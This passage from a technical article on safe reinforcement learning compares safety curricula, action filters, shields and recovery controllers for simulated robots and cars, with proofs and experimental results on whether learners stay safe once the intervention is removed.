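Toonen and Simão, in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, object that CISR has to train several additional agents to train a single learner, and they try to do without the extra agents. (They also say that CISR counts a state as safe only if the learner can get back from it to an initial state. That is the rule of *Leave no Trace*; CISR lets the designer name any states as unsafe.) Their learner works through increasingly difficult tasks. It moves to the next task after a set number of training rounds in which it has completed the current one and kept its expected cost below a chosen multiple of the limit. These conditions resemble the thresholds of CISR's teacher, except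 that the designer sets them by hand.

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2025) automates the choice of tasks. In a maze with a hazardous area between the start and the final goals, an ordinary curriculum, which considers only reward, placed practice goals inside the hazard because they were close to the start and easy to reach. The new method begins with tasks that the learner can do at low cost. Once the learner is safe in all of these, the method moves to tasks with high reward, and then towards the final tasks. In the paper's experiments, learners reached the best performance with less accumulated excess cost than under the other curricula tested.

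Neither of these methods overrides the learner, so it can still drive into a hazard during an easy task. A gentler series of tasks therefore reduces violations but doesn't rule them out. Training on easier tasks and training under an intervention solve different problems. A designer could combine them, which Turchetta and colleagues suggest for future work.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

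Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a safety mechanism can interfere with training without limiting what the learner achieves in the long run, contrary to what many researchers assume. This holds if the learner trains under one fixed filter, the least restrictive one, and the same filter stays in place afterwards.

The theorem calls this filter *perfect*. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions in state $s$ after which the system is certain to stay in the largest recoverable set, $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ then satisfies, for every state $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

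$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

On the small pond, the perfect filter allows only west on B1, north on C2 and east on D1, and never interferes elsewhere.

The learner trains in the *filtered environment*. If it proposes $a$, the next state follows from the transition probabilities for $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward is the ordinary reward for $\phi(s,a)$. This differs from CISR, where a rescue brings no reward or penalty at all. Besides the premises named earlier (a perfect filter, a safe start and unchanging transition probabilities), the theorem assumes that the filter and the rewards don't change either, that rewards are bounded, and that future rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. There are also some technical conditions that rule out badly behaved functions. The theorem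 then makes three claims:

1. The system never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. Any algorithm that is sure to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then that policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any never-failing policy can achieve in the original environment.

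Safety follows from the same step-by-step induction as before. A fixed filter is part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process with somewhat different transition probabilities. Existing convergence proofs therefore still apply, as long as their requirements hold in that process. For example, an algorithm that has to try every action in every state again and again still has to do so.

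The proof of the third claim compares two equations. Let $V_\phi(s)$ be the best return from state $s$ in the filtered environment, and $V_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the best return of any never-failing policy in the original one. Each value is the best immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$V_\phi(s) = \sup_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,\,\phi(s,a)}\big[V_\phi(s')\big] \Big\},$$

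$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,\,a}\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s')\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\sup$ stands for the highest value over the actions listed. In the upper equation, $a$ runs over all actions, but only $\phi(s,a)$ matters. Because the filter blocks unsafe actions and leaves safe ones alone, $\phi(s,a)$ runs over exactly the safe actions. The two equations are therefore the same. Because of the discount, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so $V_\phi = V_{\text{safe}}$. A filtered policy executes the same actions in training and in use, so it earns the same return in both.

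### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's benchmark is the best policy that *never* fails, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. The car whose sensors reach 30 m, for example, has to stay below about 16.6 m/s even on an empty road. On roads where walls are rare, an unprotected learner could get far more reward by driving at 30 m/s, despite occasional crashes. That difference isn't a loss by this benchmark. The trade-off between safety and performance comes from the decision to forbid all crashes, and the perfect filter adds nothing to it.

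A filter that is stricter than necessary can lower the learner's final performance. If it passes and substitutes only actions from a smaller set $A_f(s) \subset A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, the same proof works with $A_f$ in place of $A_{\text{safe}}$, so the learner converges to the best policy that the filter permits. If that policy is worse than the best safe one, more training won't close the gap. For a car 30 m from the wall with brakes of 5 m/s², the highest recoverable speed is 17.3 m/s. If the filter's backup controller brakes at only 4 m/s², the limit is 15.5 m/s, and the learner drives about a tenth slower than it safely could for as long as the filter is in place.

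The theorem also holds only "in the long run", meaning in the limit of training. It doesn't give the rate of learning under a filter, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

### The filtered car

The experiments used two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Nobody can compute a perfect filter for them, because the car's sensors supply 40 numbers at each step in one task and 72 in the other, and exact methods can handle only about six. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn a fallback policy and estimate how safe each situation is, and built the two filters described earlier from the policy and the estimate. The forward-simulating filter ran the fallback policy for up to 100 simulated steps, while the learned filter used only the safety estimate.

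Two unfiltered methods served as baselines for the two filters. One was the same learning algorithm without a filter, where a violation ended the episode. The other was constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected cost. All methods trained for the same number of steps, 100,000 for driving to a goal among pillars and 150,000 for circling quickly inside a wall, and each trained five times.

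Of the two filters, only the learned one let through any violations, and neither reduced final performance. On the goal task, both filtered learners earned almost the same return as the unfiltered one. On the circle task, the learner under the forward-simulating filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher final return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the circle task rewards speed close to a wall. An unprotected learner there keeps crashing, while the filter replaces the crashes with useful driving. On the goal task, the direct route is often free of obstacles, so the filter had less to prevent. Constrained policy optimisation learned much more slowly on both tasks. Given more time, it caught up on the goal task but stayed below the best filtered learner on the circle task.

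These experiments illustrate the theorem but don't strictly test it, since neither filter was perfect. The violation counts also leave out violations during preparation, much as with CISR's first learners. The fallback policy trained for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, and presumably reached unsafe states fairly often, since it learned by trial and error where they were. In a simulator this is harmless. The same filter can also be reused for any number of tasks, as long as the car and the unsafe states stay the same.

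### Why the results differ

Keeping one intervention lowered success on the pond by 11 to 96 percentage points, but keeping one filter on the simulated car did not reduce performance. The soft and hard resets fell short for different reasons.

The decisive difference for the soft resets is that Turchetta and colleagues removed the reset before they measured success, whereas Oh and colleagues keep the filter. If the soft reset had stayed on, no learner could have fallen in, and an attempt could have failed only by running out of time. The 11-point gap therefore reflects the mismatch between training with the reset and acting without it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

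The hard reset failed because the learner had too little time. A good policy exists under it, since learners in the optimised sequence finished their training under the hard reset and then succeeded in 96.0% of attempts. On the small pond, the fastest policy takes an average of 10.4 moves from the start to the goal with the perfect filter. With a reset to the start from every square next to the hole, it takes 11.6, counting each rescue as a move, which lowers the score by about a hundredth of a point out of nearly 6. So a reset can have almost no effect on long-run performance and still keep a learner from making progress in 110,000 steps. A perfect filter avoids most of this problem because it removes only unsafe moves and never sends the learner back. Learning can still be slow, because a distant goal is hard to find with or without a filter.

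Whether a designer can rely on the theorem therefore depends mainly on whether the mechanism can stay in place after training. Turchetta and colleagues assume that it can't, and argue that a safety controller practical enough to keep would probably be part of the machine already. An emergency brake is already part of the car, so the designer's effort is best spent making that filter as permissive as safety allows. A robot that trains under motion-capture cameras and works somewhere else has to operate without the filter there, and a policy that was optimal with the filter can be dangerous. On C2, the perfect filter changes every direction to north, so a learner that always heads south there gets the same reward as one that heads north. Without the filter, the learner that heads south falls in with probability 0.8.

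## What the learner learns, and whether it stays safe alone

How the learning algorithm records an override, such as the filter's move north on C2, largely determines what the learner learns from it.

### Two controllers in one record

CISR, SAILR and SafeExplorer all train their learners with an algorithm called PPO, which follows a *policy gradient*. It scores a run by its total reward $G$ and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, the basic form of the change after one run is proportional to

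$$\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, G,$$

where each term in the sum, $g_t$ for short, is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$.

The formula assumes that the learner chose every $a_t$. Suppose the mechanism moves north from C2 and the algorithm records "north" as the learner's choice. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the score, so every run has a negative score until the learner finds the goal. The algorithm therefore makes north less likely on C2, although the learner's choice there had no effect. Practical algorithms first subtract an estimate of the average score from each run's score, which shrinks the error but rarely removes it.

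There are at least five ways to record the step. The table assumes a filter that replaces south with north on C2 and lets north through.

| Treatment | What the record contains | What the learner finds out about heading south |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | South, then C3, with the ordinary reward | It works as well as north |
| Penalty | South, then C3, with a lower reward | It is worse than north |
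| Corrected action | North, then C3 | Nothing |
| End of the episode | South, a penalty, and nothing after it | It costs the learner the goal |
| Left out | No choice at this step, though later rewards still count | Nothing |

If the mechanism has fixed trigger states, it overrides north on C2 as well. A penalty can then teach the learner to stay away from C2, but not which way to go if it slips there.

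### Avoiding, exploiting or ignoring the override

An override can change what the learner tries to do even if it carries no penalty. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a short corridor, worth 10 points, or a long one, worth 6. On half of the robot's attempts at the short corridor, a mechanism turns it back midway, which ends the attempt with no points.

An algorithm that maximises the reward actually received assigns the short corridor a value of 5 points, so the robot learns to *avoid* the override by taking the long one. If the mechanism instead carried the robot to the goal, the short corridor would be worth 10 points even if the robot couldn't finish it alone, and the robot would *exploit* the override.

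Other algorithms *ignore* the interventions. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action in each state by assuming that the learner will choose the best action from then on. If it records the action the robot actually carried out, it learns from uninterrupted runs that continuing from the halfway point is worth 10, and from interrupted runs that turning back is worth nothing. Because it assumes the robot will continue, it values the short corridor at 10 and keeps choosing it, however often the mechanism intervenes.

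If an override turns the robot back because the corridor is dangerous, a robot that learns to avoid triggering the override is better prepared to act alone. But when interruptions are unrelated to the task, such as a technician stopping the robot for maintenance, it is better for the robot's learning to ignore them, so that it has no reason to avoid the technician.

### Leaving out the recovery controller's steps

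SafeExplorer, the 2026 method that gives walking robots a recovery controller, leaves the controller's steps out of the policy update. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of states in which the learner acts, and let $J^{\text{mix}}$ be the expected return of the learner and the recovery controller together. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in \mathcal{M}} g_t\Big],$$

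where the sum covers only the steps at which the learner acted.

The proof writes out the probability of a run. With $\mu$ for the recovery controller, it is

$$p(s_1)\prod_{s_t \in \mathcal{M}} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{s_t \notin \mathcal{M}} \mu(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the first product contains $\theta$, so only the learner's own steps contribute to the gradient. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average. The recovery still affects the estimate through $G$. If leaving the safe region leads to a fall or a long delay, the estimate attributes that outcome to the learner's earlier actions.

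Importance sampling, the standard correction for data from another controller, weights each action by $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$. This ratio is undefined when actions are continuous and the recovery controller is deterministic, as many are. Even with a stochastic recovery controller, the weighted estimate of $J^{\text{mix}}$ is generally biased.

The theorem requires that the state alone decides who acts. It doesn't cover a shield that reacts to the proposed action. Take the car 11.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where the value-based check lets it coast but not accelerate. If the learner proposes to accelerate with probability $q$ and otherwise coasts, then

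$$J = q\,G_{\text{brake}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{coast}}, \qquad \nabla J = (G_{\text{brake}} - G_{\text{coast}})\,\nabla q.$$

Leaving out the overridden steps gives only $-G_{\text{coast}}\nabla q$. If both returns are positive, the algorithm makes the car coast more often even when braking earns a higher return. Recording the learner's *proposed* action gives the correct gradient here.

Daneshmand and colleagues say that recording the proposed action biases this kind of update when it uses data from an earlier method. That seems too strong for the basic formula. If the state alone triggers the override, the ignored proposal can't affect the return, so its terms average to zero and only add noise. The bias comes from recording the recovery controller's action as the learner's.

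### How SafeExplorer performed

The average falls per training run, over ten runs each, were as follows.

| Simulated robot | Standard PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if falls while training the recovery controller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

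The last column assigns the recovery controller's full overhead to a single training run, so the reduction grows if designers reuse the controller. The comparison also depends on the other method. Two methods that only limit expected falls had 17 and 9 falls on the half-cheetah, similar to SafeExplorer, but earned about 30% less reward. On the ant, one of them had about as many falls as SafeExplorer and earned less than half the reward.

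Leaving steps out accounts for only part of this success. Used without SafeExplorer's other additions, it gave the lowest reward of any version on the half-cheetah. The gradient also has no information about what to do outside the safe region, so SafeExplorer adds an imitation term that trains the learner to copy the recovery controller's actions from successful recoveries only. This restriction mattered most on the ant, whose recovery controller completed only 70 to 91% of its rescues. SafeExplorer reached a fixed reward threshold there in all ten runs, while versions without the restriction reached it in at most two.

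With recovery switched off after training, the ant learners fell 90 times on average during the evaluation, compared with 939 for standard PPO. They had become much more capable on their own, but they were still not safe. The Go1 learners earned less reward without recovery than with it.

Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery controller stays on after training. If it doesn't, the relevant quantity is the learner's return alone, $J$, and the two can differ by as much as

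$$|J - J^{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the learner would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%. $\beta$ can't be measured directly during training, because the learner never acts alone. SafeExplorer enlarges the safe region during training, so the learner gradually acts in more states, but on the Go1 the recovery controller still acted in about 5% of steps at the end.

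### When a learner is safe without the intervention

CISR comes with a condition for safety after removal. Besides the budget $\tau_i$ on trigger entries, Turchetta and colleagues give the learner a limit $\kappa_i$ on the average number of times it enters an unsafe state per episode under intervention $i$. Their Proposition 1 states that if

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa,$$

then every policy that meets both limits under the intervention also meets the original limit $\kappa$ without it.

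To see why, imagine running the same policy twice with the same random slips, once with the intervention and once without. The two runs are identical until the learner first enters a trigger state, so the probability of getting that far is also the same. A learner that fails alone either visits a trigger state on the way or doesn't:

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr(\text{fails alone}) &\le \Pr(\text{enters a trigger state}) + \Pr(\text{fails without entering one}) \\ &\le \tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa.\end{aligned}$$

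The first probability is at most $\tau_i$ because the chance of at least one entry can't exceed the expected number of entries. The second is at most $\kappa_i$ because a run without a trigger state is equally likely with and without the intervention. Unsafe states end the episode, so the expected number of failures equals the probability of failing.

If every unsafe state is also a trigger state, the condition simplifies to $\tau_i \le \kappa$, because no run can fail without entering a trigger state and the second probability is therefore zero. On the ten-by-ten pond, a learner acting alone falls in at most 10% of episodes if it keeps to the soft resets' budget of 0.1 trigger-state entries per episode, and never falls if it keeps to the hard reset's budget of zero.

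The limit can be far above the true risk. If a learner on the small pond slips onto C2 in one episode out of ten and always heads north from there, it never falls in. But the learner's choice on C2 has no effect during training, so CISR's intervention gives it no reason to prefer north. If it heads south instead, it falls in during at least 8% of episodes, close to the 10% limit.

By the same argument, the designer can safely test a finished learner. The designer stops all learning, leaves the intervention on, and counts the episodes in which the learner enters a trigger state. If every unsafe state is a trigger state, the learner's failure rate without the intervention can't be higher than the rate of these episodes. If the learner enters no trigger state in 300 episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This holds only if later episodes start in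 the same way, last no longer and take place in the same environment.

### Why trained learners miss the condition

The landing task shows how much real learners can deviate from Proposition 1. The figures below come from a single round of the 2020 experiment, so they differ slightly from the earlier averages.

| Training | Failures per learner during training | Failed flights when alone |
|---|---|---|
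| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Optimised sequence | 1.6 | 10.5% |
| No intervention | 1,229 | 7.9% |

The narrow funnel had the fewest failures in training and the most afterwards. Few failures in training are mainly evidence that the intervention works, and they provide little information about the learner.

Proposition 1 isn't wrong here, because it covers only policies that meet the limits, and nothing guarantees that a learner will have found such a policy when training stops. CISR's learning algorithm penalises the learner for exceeding its budget and raises the penalty while the excess continues. In the experiments the penalty was capped, so a learner that gained enough from being rescued could keep exceeding the budget. The funnels also let some failures through, and these failures count towards $\kappa_i$. The proposition also assumes that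 the time limit is the same in training and testing, but it was 500 steps in training and 2,000 in the tests. This difference probably matters little for good learners, which land within 250 steps.

Proposition 1 also implies that a learner that fails in 10.5% of flights alone must average at least 0.105 trigger entries and failures combined per flight of the same length under a funnel. Counting rescues at the end of training could therefore have warned the designer before the first unprotected flight.

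### Ending the episode at a blocked action

SAILR, which compares the risk of each action with the risk of its backup, needs neither a penalty weight nor a budget. When it blocks an action, the backup takes over the robot, but the learner's record of the run ends there with a reward of −1. Being blocked is therefore worse for the learner than failing, because ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and a failed learner receives 0 from then on. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these shortened records.

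Wagener and colleagues prove a limit for the finished learner without the mechanism. If its return on the shortened runs is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then

$$\text{risk alone} \;\le\; B + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the limit from Theorem 2, which already applied during training. Removing the mechanism adds at most $\varepsilon$. Let $P$ be the discounted probability that the mechanism ever blocks the learner. If the learner replaced every blocked action with a permitted one, it would lose no ordinary reward and would avoid the penalty, so its present return is at least $P$ below the best possible. Therefore $P \le \varepsilon$. Up to the first blocked action, the learner behaves the same with and without the mechanism, as in the proof of Proposition 1. Removing the mechanism can therefore add at most $P$ to the risk.

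In practice $\varepsilon$ has to be very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the return can be as high as 100. A learner that earns 99 out of a possible 100 has $\varepsilon = 1$, and the limit says nothing about its safety. A larger penalty helps, because with a penalty of size $c$ the added risk is at most $\varepsilon/c$. At $c = 100$, the same $\varepsilon$ adds only 0.01. The drawback is that a larger penalty can push the learner further from the best policy. The paper's limit on the loss in return, apart from $\varepsilon$, is

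$$\Big(c + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,P^*,$$

where $P^*$ is the probability that the mechanism would block the policy the learner is compared with. If $P^* = 0.01$, raising $c$ from 1 to 100 roughly doubles this limit, from 1 point to 2.

### Every blocked action needs an alternative

The proof replaces each blocked action with one that the mechanism allows, so every state with a blocked action must also have an allowed one. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property *partial*. Without this property, even a perfectly trained learner can be unsafe alone.

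Suppose a robot can stay outside a tunnel and earn nothing, or drive through it and earn one point per step for ten steps. The tunnel ends at a ledge, where the robot is moving too fast to stop and the mechanism blocks every action. Ignoring the discount, driving in earns $10 - 1 = 9$ points after the penalty of 1, so the best policy drives in and relies on the mechanism to catch the robot. Without the mechanism, the robot goes over the edge. Raising the penalty to 20 would keep the robot out of this tunnel, but not out of one with 30 rewarding steps. If the robot could brake at the ledge and the mechanism allowed it, the best policy would collect the ten points and brake, with or without the mechanism.

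SAILR's own rule always allows at least one action, because it compares each action's risk with the backup's average risk, and the least risky action can't exceed that average. This holds even where every action is fatal, because no action there is worse than the backup. SAILR therefore has to intervene earlier, by blocking the step after which every action is fatal.

An intervention with fixed trigger states overrides every action in those states, so the learner has no allowed action there. CISR therefore relies on its budget to keep the learner out of them. SAILR's guarantee can extend to backups that do things the learner can't, such as an external kill switch, but in every reachable state where the mechanism might intervene, the learner must have some action of its own that the mechanism would allow.

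A 2021 experiment with the half-cheetah suggests that the condition matters in practice. One mechanism predicted the height of the robot's body one action ahead and blocked any action that would take it out of range. It allowed no violations in training, but the finished learners were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the set of blocked actions wasn't partial. A body already rising fast may leave the permitted range whatever the learner does next. Mechanisms that planned several steps ahead produced learners that were consistently safe alone.

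### 880 learners with the protection on and off

In the largest of these tests of dependence, a 2022 study, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 learners on three simulated tasks, using four kinds of safety mechanism and two learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each combination. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two were to dock a spacecraft with another, in two dimensions and in three, at no more than 0.2 m/s. After training, each learner performed its task 100 times, with the mechanism on and with it off.

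The table shows the success rates of learners trained with PPO under a mechanism that simulates its backup controller forward.

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Mechanism on | Mechanism off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

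In 2D docking, learners without a penalty depended heavily on the mechanism. The penalty reduced the dependence but didn't remove it, and also lowered success while the mechanism was on. In 3D docking, learners with the penalty did well with the mechanism on or off. The small size of the penalty may partly explain these results. Each overridden step in the docking tasks subtracted 0.001 points and an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, so being overridden at every step subtracted no more than the one point earned for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

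They conclude that learners "sometimes" become dependent, and that the random seed determines which ones do. They cite the larger spread of results with the mechanism off as evidence. This evidence is weak for success rates. Any set of passes and failures with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47, the value in the paper, whether every learner succeeds a third of the time or a third of the learners always succeed. Success rates for each seed would distinguish these two cases.

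Recording the corrected action didn't prevent dependence either, since learners trained this way in 2D docking also did worse once the mechanism was off. This fits the table of treatments, because the record omits the actions that the mechanism replaced. Across the study, the mechanisms least likely to create dependence switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to how late these mechanisms step in, which leaves the learner more room to explore.

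Learners trained with a penalty for each violation but no override mechanism were consistently among the best when acting alone. On a physical machine, however, they would have had to commit those violations to learn from them.

### A heavier penalty

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used a much larger penalty in *Learning When to Act*. Their learners balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart and simulated quadrotors, choosing both each command and how long to hold it. A shield replaced commands that it predicted would lead too far from balance, and the learner lost 100 points for each override.

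With SAC, a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, the shield overrode the trained learners in 0% of steps on the pendulum, the cart and a two-dimensional quadrotor. A run without overrides goes exactly as it would without the shield, so this is good evidence that the learners don't need it under the tested conditions. Each test had 100 episodes, so even if none had an override, a learner's failure rate without the shield could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

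A learner that rarely needs overrides can also start needing them again when conditions change. One trained with another algorithm kept the pole balanced with overrides in only about 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30%, the shield took over in almost 14% of steps. Every run still ended safely, but a designer who had removed the shield after the first test would have had no protection in the second. Varying the mass during training removed the problem.

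The two studies had different results for PPO. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a safety mechanism, although PPO learners became dependent on the mechanism more often. Haroon and colleagues found that PPO on the pendulum either settled on the shortest intervals between commands or kept triggering the shield. They suggest that algorithms that reuse stored experience learn more from rare, heavy penalties. Since the tasks and penalties differed, the results don't show that either algorithm is better in general.

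### Removing the intervention or keeping it

Even if the mechanism will stay in place, it matters how safe the learner is alone, because a learner that needs frequent rescuing is more exposed to the mechanism's faults. Suppose the mechanism fails once in a thousand rescues. A learner that needs ten rescues per episode then fails in about 1% of episodes, while one that needs a single rescue in a hundred episodes fails in about one in 100,000. So it is worth teaching the learner to avoid overrides, provided the penalty doesn't reduce performance too much. In the docking results with the mechanism on, the penalty lowered success in two dimensions and raised it in three.

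A permanent mechanism also makes it possible to monitor the learner. A rise in overrides can reveal a change in the machine or its surroundings before anything has gone wrong, as with the lighter pole, whereas without the mechanism the first sign of the change may be a crash.

Sometimes the override mechanism has to be removed after training, for example because it relies on laboratory cameras. The learner then has to learn during training to avoid overrides, either because they carry a penalty or because they end the episode, and an action filter should leave it a permitted action in every state. Before removing the mechanism, the designer can count how often the learner still enters states that trigger it under the conditions expected in use, including changes in load, friction and episode length. If the count is too high for the safety limit, the learner may still be safe alone, but the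 designer can't find out without training it further or risking a failure.
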